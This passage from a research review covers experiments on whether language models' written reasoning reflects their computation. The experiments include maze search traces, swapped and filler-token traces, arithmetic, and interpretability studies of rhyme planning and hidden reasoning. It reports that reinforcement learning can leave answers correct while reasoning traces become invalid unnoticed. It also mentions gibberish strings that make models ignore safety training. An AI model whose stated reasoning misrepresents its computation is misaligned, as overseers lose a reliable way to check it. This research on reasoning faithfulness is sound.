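| close 1 0 c3 c0 | The search reaches the goal and stops | 3 + 0 |

The path is then (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). Every total here is 3 because every cell the search touches is on a shortest route. A larger example in Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), *Performative Thinking?*, shows why the sum is useful. The start is at (18, 11) and the goal is at (15, 12). The neighbour on the goal's side has a total of 1 + 3 = 4 and the one on the far side has 1 + 5 = 6, so the search reaches the goal without exploring the far side.

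Lehnert and colleagues found that models trained on traces and paths did better than larger models trained on paths alone, even with a tenth of the training examples. Their models reproduced traces thousands of tokens long without error on more than 90% of test mazes. They described such a model as learning the "entire thinking process", including the failed attempts.

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a checker that replays a model's trace step by step. It rejects the trace at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall, creating a cell that isn't next to the last one explored, or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects traces that never reach the goal or that imply a different path from the one the model gives. A valid trace doesn't have to be efficient, but one illegal step among thousands of tokens makes it invalid.

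### Right answers after wrong searches

Valmeekam and colleagues trained each model on 500,000 grids of 30 by 30 cells. The models had about 380 million parameters, which started at random values, so they had not been trained on human text beforehand. One model learned from mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces corridors that never form loops. Another learned from grids in which 30% to 50% of the cells were randomly placed walls, so routes could loop.

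On new Wilson mazes, the first model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came after a valid trace. The random-wall model solved 56.2% of new grids of its own kind, with valid traces for 81.1% of those it solved. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if the trace were a reliable guide to the answer, the share of valid traces would be 100%. That standard is demanding, because a person can make one mistake in several pages of notes and still reason their way out of a maze.

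Harder mazes give stronger evidence, because the link between reasoning and answer weakened as the searches got longer. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, the model was right 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of its right answers had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it was right only 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of its right answers had valid traces. On easy mazes that needed fewer than 1,000 tokens, which the training data also left out, 93.2% of its right answers had valid traces.

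In their most surprising experiment, they trained a model on mazes whose traces had been shuffled. Each training example contained a maze, then a well-formed search of a different maze with a different start and goal, and then the correct path through the first maze.

The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first generation also make corridors without loops, and Drunkard's Walk carves out open caves.

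| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

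The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They typically began by exploring a cell that was not the start, or one that was a wall in the given maze, but still gave a correct path. The random-wall result held when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with different initial weights and with a different shuffle.

These models cannot have found their paths by following the searches they wrote, because those searches were of other mazes. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that written reasoning helps because of what it means. The result doesn't explain why the swapped traces helped so much. If a model trained on correct traces makes a mistake halfway through its search, it has a faulty search in its input when it writes the path, whereas a model trained on swapped traces has learned not to rely on the search. That might account for some of the advantage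 of swapped traces, but the researchers did not test this. They also didn't train a model on meaningless tokens of the same length, which would have shown whether the traces needed to look like searches.

Mixing the two kinds of trace made the models worse. Valmeekam and colleagues used 50,000 Wilson mazes and varied the share of swapped traces. Models with a quarter, a half and three quarters of their traces swapped solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of Wilson mazes, and accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

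The half-swapped model complicates this conclusion, because 81.2% of its right answers followed valid traces. That share would have been about half if the model had written valid and invalid traces equally often and been right equally often after each. So it either wrote valid traces more often or was right more often after writing them.

### Reinforcement learning and very long traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their maze models with reinforcement learning, as developers do with reasoning models. They used 10,000 new mazes and GRPO, the method behind R1. Every model got better at its own kind of maze, but the effect on the traces varied. The accuracy of the Wilson model with correct traces rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its right answers had valid traces about as often as before. The random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its right answers with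 valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model with swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy, and none of its traces were valid.

So this training can either preserve sound reasoning or make it worse. The random-wall model is the more worrying of the two because its traces were mostly valid at first, and anyone who looked only at its rising accuracy would have missed their decline.

Palod and colleagues studied the length of the traces. They gave the Wilson model 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, where A* needs very little searching. The model solved five. On some of the easiest grids, it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit without giving a valid path.

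On new Wilson mazes, longer searches by A* did go with longer traces from the model. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.98. On random-wall grids it was 0.02. Palod and colleagues infer that the model approximately recalls its training data and does not adapt its effort to the problem. The open grids are trivial for a person, but they were strange to a model that had only ever seen narrow corridors. The result therefore fits a model that has learned to search corridors and nothing else about as well as it fits recall. Either way, a very long trace can be a sign that the problem is unfamiliar and not that it is hard. (Whether length tracks human effort is a separate dispute.)

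### The position built on these results

In a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kambhampati and colleagues use the maze results to argue that researchers should stop treating written reasoning as thinking. They say the habit is wishful, has little concrete evidence behind it, creates false confidence and may lead research in fruitless directions. Researchers who try to make models "think" longer, or think more efficiently by shortening their text, assume that length measures thought. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the reinforcement learning used for R1 favours longer text partly because of how it spreads the reward over the tokens, and that people mistook the growing length for better reasoning.

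Summaries of their claim tend to omit its limits. They say that written reasoning need not have a meaning people can interpret, not that it never can. Models learn from human text, so a passage may read like a sound argument because such arguments are common in the training data, regardless of what the model is computing. Their objection concerns what a user can learn from the text, not research into how the text helps the model. It covers only the raw text, not the tidied summaries that companies show their customers.

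They also cite other studies. In a 2026 study of question answering, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained Llama and Qwen models on right answers paired with either correct or incorrect steps, and the models trained on incorrect steps were sometimes more accurate. Dualformer, a maze model, improved after training on A* traces with steps removed at random. Kambhampati and colleagues say that removing steps destroys the meaning of the trace, but this seems too strong, since the remaining steps are still true of the maze. They also note that an early version of R1 became less accurate when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English instead of a mixture of English and Chinese.

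The researchers advise checking a solution directly. They would not rely on written reasoning to monitor models in safety-critical work, and they would let developers train models to write whatever intermediate text improves the answer, even if nobody can read that text.

In place of thinking, they suggest that written reasoning is a learned addition to the prompt:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

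The formula means that the model is more likely to solve a task when extra text is added to the prompt. T is the prompt that states the task, and PA, for "prompt augmentation", is the text added to it. LLM(x) is what the model writes when given x, Sol(y, T) means that y solves the task, and P is the probability that it does. In the maze experiments, T is the maze, PA is the search trace, and LLM(T + PA) is the path.

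It is hard to find an addition that works. Kambhampati and colleagues write the addition as PA = f_θ(T, LLM), where the function f picks an addition to suit the task T and the model LLM, and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. A reasoning model has this function built in, since it writes its own addition before it answers. The formula doesn't require PA to make sense to a person. As support, Kambhampati and colleagues cite gibberish strings that can make a model ignore its safety training.

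Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative and a direction for future work. It rules out very little, since a correct derivation satisfies the inequality and so does a row of dots if the dots help. Under the formula, useful text raises the chance of success, but nothing in the formula specifies which text will be useful. They do guess that the added text brings a problem closer to the model's training data, which could be tested.

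### Intermediate results or room to compute

Another account is that the model uses the content of the text. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that a model's own text becomes part of its input, so the text can provide extra steps and a lasting record of intermediate results. Boman reports no experiments and adds that the record may be wrong and that later steps may not use it.

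A model needs such a record because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each new token. If a calculation has twenty steps, each depending on the one before, the model may run out of layers before the last step. Once it has written down the result of step ten, it can start from there.

A third possibility is that the extra tokens help by letting the model do more computation, whatever their content. Early tests in 2023 went against this, since replacing written reasoning with dots gave no benefit in commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that dots can help in principle. In its task, 3SUM, the model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7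 both end in zero. A model with 34 million parameters learned to answer perfectly when it had dots before the answer, and failed without them.

Dots suit 3SUM because the work can be done in parallel. The model can add one pair of items at each dot, then look for a third item that cancels the sum. Dots are less suited to calculations in which each step needs the previous result. Information can pass from one dot to the next only by moving up through the layers, so adding dots never adds depth. A model with dots stays within the complexity class TC⁰, the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, while enough written steps can take it beyond that class.

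The small model also needed training examples that broke the task into independent pairs. It did not learn to use the dots when later steps in the examples depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning.

Large models no longer need that training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. It rose only three percentage points when the model had to add two numerical facts.

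The dots have no meaning as text, but the model had stored intermediate results there. The researchers could read values such as a retrieved fact from the activations at the dots. Copying those activations from one problem into another pushed the model towards the first problem's answer, and in 13% of cases made it give that answer.

This could explain the results with swapped traces. A trace from another maze could give a model thousands of tokens in which to work out its own path. Valmeekam and colleagues measured only the text, so nobody knows whether this happened. The drop in accuracy with mixed traces is hard to explain if space is all that matters, since both kinds of trace provide it. Brauer and colleagues similarly found that filler numbers helped more in counting order than scrambled. A model may need the extra tokens to be predictable as well as numerous.

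Extra room to compute differs from written reasoning, though. With dots, DeepSeek V3 formed the intermediate values of an equation in much the same layer-by-layer order as without them, but spread over more positions. When it wrote its steps out, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it, so for that task, at least, the written steps tracked what the model was computing.

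### Content, length and harder arithmetic

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested the effect of length without inserting unfamiliar text. They asked 25 models the same questions many times, then paired short and long answers from the same model that followed the same plan. Without this matching, extra length can look harmful because models tend to write more when they are struggling.

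When answers followed the same plan, their length had little effect on accuracy. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the longer answers of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the shorter ones. In a family of smaller models trained on R1's output, the longer answers were about two points more accurate. A labeller that did not know which answers were right then classified the extra text. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference, but checking a result or testing it by substitution was more common when the longer answer was right and the shorter one wrong.

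In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models a concise solution padded with fluent but irrelevant text. The models did about as well as with the concise solution alone, whereas a real explanation of similar length raised every model's score, by 2 to 25 points. These results count against the view that extra tokens help regardless of their content. But the study relied on another language model to judge whether two answers shared a plan, and the gains in the natural answers were small. On commonsense questions, the models sometimes did worse with longer explanations.

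*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested swapped traces on arithmetic problems. Palod and Kambhampati are also authors, so this is the same group testing its own idea. They used iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that records exactly which quantities each answer depends on. A problem might state how many manatees live in a salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, then ask for the total number of organs. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

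They trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. With correct traces, the model solved essentially all new problems in this range. With swapped traces it solved 81.7%, slightly fewer than the 87.6% solved by a model with no written reasoning, whereas in the mazes swapped traces had been far better than none.

On problems with 23 operations, the correct-trace model still answered 58.0% correctly. The swapped-trace model scored 17.4% and the model without traces 17.7%, little better than the roughly 15% from always answering zero. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a grid of the same size, while harder word problems need a longer chain of calculations. One would expect this if written steps carry results that the model can't work out in one go.

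They also scrambled the words in the first part of each trace. With roughly the first tenth of the sentences scrambled, accuracy stayed close to that of the correct-trace model, even on the hardest problems, although no trace passed the checker. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a trace's meaning doesn't matter, because the scrambled sentences still contained the right names and numbers and the later sentences were intact. The model could therefore still write down and use most of its intermediate results.

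Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes reasoned badly but got the right answer. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its right answers had invalid traces, and at 23 operations 31.6% did. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 did not follow the required format. In another 234, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the same value as the right one, and in 119 it later multiplied its error by zero. Such coincidences are common with only 23 possible values, so these percentages would probably be lower in ordinary arithmetic. But in over half of the 750 traces, a reader could find the fault only by going back to the problem.

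The same study casts doubt on earlier evidence of planning. Ye and colleagues, who designed iGSM, noticed that their models calculated only the quantities a question needed, and took this as a sign that the models planned ahead. But every training trace also calculated only the needed quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything, the model also calculated unnecessary quantities, an average of 2.5 on problems with 15 operations.

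They also took problems with 20 operations and asked the original model about a different quantity from the same text. The share of its right answers that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps belonged to the calculation for the original question. So whether the model avoided unnecessary steps depended partly on how people had posed the questions. But more than 96% of its right answers still contained none, which is hard to explain if it was only running through a habitual calculation.

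### From small models to large ones

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their experiment on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from human text. They trained it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search written in English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models. Training on swapped traces raised the model's accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%.

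But training on paths alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing. On depth-first mazes, the model solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% after paths alone. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze, and the swapped traces never beat paths alone by more than half a percentage point. With correct traces, every right answer on the three corridor types followed a valid trace. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the format, which would explain the high score with paths alone but not why correct traces did better than swapped ones.

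The central result, that the search of another maze works as well as the right one, did not hold for the one pretrained model tested. One model on one task can't settle the matter, but anyone who claims that the result extends to pretrained models now needs evidence for it. A model pretrained on human text already connects sentences with what they describe, whereas a model that starts from random numbers can learn only from its later training that "close 0 2" describes a cell. This fits the experiment with the file-moving agent, which also used Qwen3-8B and usually moved the wrong file after receiving reasoning written for the opposite version of its task.

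The training also differs. No developer deliberately pairs problems with the reasoning for other problems. Reasoning models mostly learn from text they wrote themselves, and reinforcement learning favours whatever text tends to precede right answers. If correct intermediate results help on hard problems, as they did in the arithmetic, this training should tend to keep them. It doesn't reward keeping steps that don't help or fixing errors that do no harm.

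The gap between right answers and valid reasoning seems more likely to carry over to other models than the success of swapped traces. It appeared in both mazes and arithmetic, even though the models had learned only from correct examples, and it grew on problems harder than those in the training data. Qwen3-8B showed it too, with only 33.7% of its right answers following a valid search on the caves made by Drunkard's Walk, which it had not trained on. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their small models to the most advanced ones, whose reasoning would need to be tested separately. Outsiders can't easily run those tests while the largest American developers hide the raw reasoning text.

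## Planning inside the model: the rhyming couplet

The maze and arithmetic experiments tested searches and calculations that models write out. A model might also plan without writing anything down, and the best evidence that one does comes from rhyming poetry. A poet who reaches the end of a line with no rhyme in mind may find that none fits, so it helps to choose the last word first. A language model produces one token at a time, so it could also write a plausible line and look for a rhyme only at the end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, had candidate rhymes in its activations before it began the line. The researchers had expected it to improvise.

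### Finding and changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues considered single neurons hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce much of the model's computation with 30 million artificial neurons, called features, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, they label a feature "rabbit" if it is active on mentions of rabbits in many contexts.

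They then pick a word the model has written and work backwards from it. For each active feature, they calculate how much it increased other features and, through them, the chosen word. Removing the weak links leaves a diagram of the steps that apparently led to the word. They treat this diagram as a hypothesis because it describes the transcoder, which copies the model imperfectly. To test it, they return to the original model, turn a feature down or up, and see whether the text changes as the diagram predicts.

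In the main example, the prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced "rabbit" back to important features that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of the first line activated features for its rhyming sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made that word more likely at the end of the second line.

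When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit", without the word "like" from the original line. In that line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. This is the experiment's most important finding, because a model that picked its rhyme at the last moment could still end on "rabbit", but the rhyme would not have influenced the words before it.

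They also took a "green" feature from another poem and injected it while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". They tried this at each position in the text, and it changed the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

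Both new lines make sense and lead naturally to their last word, but neither rhymes with "light". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word, or the researchers may have counted successes a little too generously.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The experiment therefore shows that this model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

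### How much this resembles a person's plan

Miller, Galanter and Pribram's letter-writer decided what to do after lunch and left the details until later. Haiku's plan is similarly partial, since the model has one or two possible last words before it starts the line but hasn't chosen the words in between. It also works backwards from a goal, a method Simon and Newell described in people. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that people plan ahead when they speak even though their general planning ability is limited, and suggest that language models could use similarly simple planning.

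But the plan covers a single line and aims at one word. It has no subgoals, and nothing in the task required the model to revise it. The researchers themselves forced the change from "rabbit" to "habit". Bratman and colleagues held that a useful plan survives small disturbances but changes in response to large ones, which the couplet experiment did not test. The lines about the moon hint that the model may not revise a failing plan, since a person who noticed that "green" doesn't rhyme with "light" would normally drop it. However, the researchers may have strengthened the feature so much that the model could not recover.

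### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, because the model and its transcoder are private. Researchers have instead tested models whose weights are public. Their results conflict, partly because the researchers disagree on what counts as planning.

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with, say, "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference at one token while the model processed a new poem. In one poem, the first line ended in "brick", and without steering the model's second line ended in "enduring every trick". When they steered the model towards the "pain" rhyme, the second line ended in "enduring sun and rain".

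To check whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. Every model produced a word with the right sound more often than chance. The models completed steered lines with the new sound about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

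That seems too strong, because in most of the models steering worked only on the last word of the first line. If an experimenter makes "brick" resemble "pain" in the activations, the model may continue as though the first line had ended in "pain", without having chosen its own rhyme yet. Steering at the line break, where Haiku's planned words were active, had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

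*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.) Under this definition, a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word more than one token later and to write words that prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. This doesn't count as planning, because the model would write "is" in between even if it didn't represent "Austin" yet.

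They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "a" or "an" before it can write "accountant". The largest model usually chose "an" when the sentence needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold helped mid-sized models that had chosen the wrong article. So these models can plan, but here only one word ahead.

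In rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that the models chose earlier words to lead up to a rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers changed the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than those in the original line. In a few cases, the largest model seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

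Part of the conflict comes from assuming that a model uses any information its activations contain. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The probes did well on many models, and generally better on larger ones. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a nearly identical poem whose first line ended in, for example, "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma 3 27B, 67% of the second lines took the new rhyme. In the 13 other models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, no more than 7% did. Replacing the activations at the first line's rhyme word changed the rhyme in nearly all of them, so most models apparently keep using the information at that word and not the copy at the line break.

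Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems, but their result agrees with the earlier steering experiments, which also singled out Gemma 3 27B. Other models might still store a planned word at the end of the first line rather than at the break, but Hanna and Ameisen looked there in the Qwen models and found little that shaped the second line.

An apparent replication in much smaller models did not hold up. In April, Jacopin (2026) reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had a planning site like Haiku's. He added a correction in July because steering had worked at the last token before the rhyme, not at the line break, so it may only have forced the next word.

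In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) steered three small models at the line break and had them write the whole next line. In one Gemma set-up, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word and ends with the poem's own rhyme. He also replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activations alone. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Haiku result, since his models had at most 2.6 billion parameters.

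Together, the studies support planning in Haiku and something close to it in Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 70B, which is larger than Gemma, showed no such effect at the line break, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training may be part of the reason. When a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model failed to prepare for it. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so it is penalized for poor preparation. Reasoning models might therefore plan further ahead, but none of these studies tested that.

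### Reading an agent's next moves

Finding a way across a grid requires a longer plan than writing a rhyming couplet. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model received the whole map as text, wrote its reasoning, and moved one cell at a time. The researchers trained a probe to predict up to ten moves at once from the model's activations, taken either just before the written reasoning began or just after it ended.

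The probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% of the time after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better before the reasoning. It got all five moves right in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning and in fewer cases after it. A second probe identified about 75% of the grid's cells before the reasoning and 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that writing the reasoning shifts the information in the activations away from the layout and the longer route and towards the next action.

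This is weak evidence for a long plan. The probe gets five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, but routes often continue in the same direction. A probe that detected only the goal's rough location could therefore get several moves right without reading any plan. The probe also misses information that must be present after the reasoning, since by then the model gives its next move a probability close to 1.

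When Arghal and colleagues changed the activations at the positions their probes had read, one layer at a time, the model's behaviour did not change. They could alter its moves only by replacing activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the map or immediately before the action. So they have not shown that the moves their probe decoded were a plan the model used. The recovered maps do help explain some of its mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered.

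They also gave the model a subgoal in one set of grids, where it had to fetch a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal. It succeeded every time. With the door removed, it still collected the useless key in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, that association may partly explain why it fetched the key even when there was a door to open.

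### Two planning abilities

A model may be good at one part of planning and poor at another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), using 1,040 questions about formal planning problems, divided equally among eight types of task. They ran open models from three families with and without written reasoning, and also with files where the model could track its search.

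They then fitted statistical models from educational testing, which estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. The best compromise between accuracy and simplicity had two abilities:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires. The function σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 10% chance on the second answers correctly only 9% of the time.

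Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers which actions are possible now and what each would change. In the household game, this would include knowing that the agent must open a closed cabinet before taking something out. They call the second structural enumeration, which covers what the agent could ever reach and what must be true at some point in every successful plan. For example, if the task is to put the spray bottle on the toilet, the agent must hold the bottle at some point. Planning researchers call these necessary conditions landmarks, which are close to what Simon and Newell meant by subgoals.

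Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning were better at operational reasoning, but barely better at structural enumeration. On the hardest type of task, which asks what actions can ever become possible, the models were right only 2.9% of the time when they had to produce the answer. They did far better with multiple-choice answers, so they could often recognize an answer that they couldn't produce.

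To test their interpretation, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of what could be reached. Its score on one type of reachability question rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program. This supports the idea that enumeration is the weak point, but the correct list hardly helped with the other two types of question that depend on it. The score on landmark questions fell from 53.8% to 52.3%, and the score on the hardest type rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%.

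No people took the test, so it can't show whether human planning divides in the same way. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and the ability that stayed flat across the tested models may be better in the largest current models. At least in the models tested, written reasoning seems to help more with following the consequences of a step than with seeing which steps every route requires.

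### Does the reasoning happen out of sight?

A model that can choose a rhyme without writing a plan may do much of its other reasoning internally too. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas led to features for Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". The model had identified the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

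In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues that researchers should treat such hidden computation as the main place where models reason. He points out that asking for written reasoning changes the text, the activations, and the amount of computation all at once. If reasoning depends mainly on the text, changing the text's meaning should change the answer more than changing its length does. If it depends mainly on extra computation, other ways of providing that computation should help just as much. If it depends mainly on the activations, they should often determine the answer before the text states it, and changing them should change the answer even when the text is incomplete or misleading.

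Wang thinks the third account fits current evidence best. He cites probes that can predict whether an answer will be right before the model has finished writing, and experiments in which steering a few features improves reasoning without any written steps. Researchers can also sometimes read an agent's choice of tool from its activations before it writes any reasoning. The maze models with swapped traces also fit this account, since they found correct paths while writing searches of other mazes.

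A result on arithmetic seems to support the argument particularly strongly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had two small models solve school mathematics problems with written steps. They then asked the models for the answer alone and copied in the activations from a single token of the written solution. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one copy led to the right answer, even though some of the written solutions were wrong. When they replaced the successful copies with random numbers of the same size, only 20.7% of the replacements still led to the right answer.

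The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token at about half of the layers. For a solution of a hundred tokens, that would allow about 1,600 attempts, and only one had to succeed. The copied activations also often made the model write out its steps despite the instruction not to. Copies from early tokens worked best, although those tokens come before most of the calculations. So in many cases the copied activations may have triggered step-by-step working that produced the answer, and need not have contained the answer themselves.

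Wang concedes that the text matters most when the written steps are part of the solution, for example when a written plan determines which documents the model retrieves or when a separate program carries out the steps. He also accepts that extra computation can explain more than either text or activations when a problem needs a lot of search, and that no single account fits programming tasks.

His own experiments follow the same pattern. He compared the best method of each kind, using equal amounts of computation. Methods that act on the activations led by 1.9 percentage points on school mathematics, methods that act on the text led by 2.3 points on questions that required a retrieval plan, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. On programming, the leading methods were within 0.6 points of each other. Hidden computation therefore led on only one of the four public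 benchmarks, by a small margin, which is much less than the title of his paper suggests.

Text and hidden computation also affect each other, though the title makes them sound like alternatives. The file-moving agent chose a file through its activations, as it makes all its decisions, but the reasoning that researchers inserted had changed those activations. Many agent tasks are also close to Wang's first exception, because the agent has to find information, write it down and use it several actions later.

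## Models' written reasoning compared with people's

Researchers have also given models and people the same problems. The best-known of these comparisons, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), compared effort, using the number of tokens a model wrote before it answered and the time people took. The model wrote more on problems that took people longer. This would be expected if written reasoning were a kind of thinking aloud, but there are other possible explanations.

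### Tokens and seconds

De Varda and colleagues used seven types of problem. Two were arithmetic, one with sums written in digits and the other with sums written in words. The others were syllogisms, judgments about whether statements are consistent, inferences about relations (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), short stories about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turned into another and applies the same change to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers counted tokens because a model's speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

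De Varda and colleagues mainly studied DeepSeek's R1. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlation between the number of tokens R1 generated and people's response times as 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 across types. De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern in five other open models.

The correlation of 0.97 is less remarkable than it looks, because it comes from seven points, one for each type of problem, and mostly reflects that sums are quick and ARC puzzles are slow for everyone. The correlations within each type are more informative. A correlation of 0.57 there accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times.

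The finding has held up on other tasks. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that the length of three leading models' reasoning predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people and eight models to pick the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the correct answer is the phone. Arthur chose this task because a question's form doesn't reveal how hard it is, so a model can't just write more whenever a problem looks difficult.

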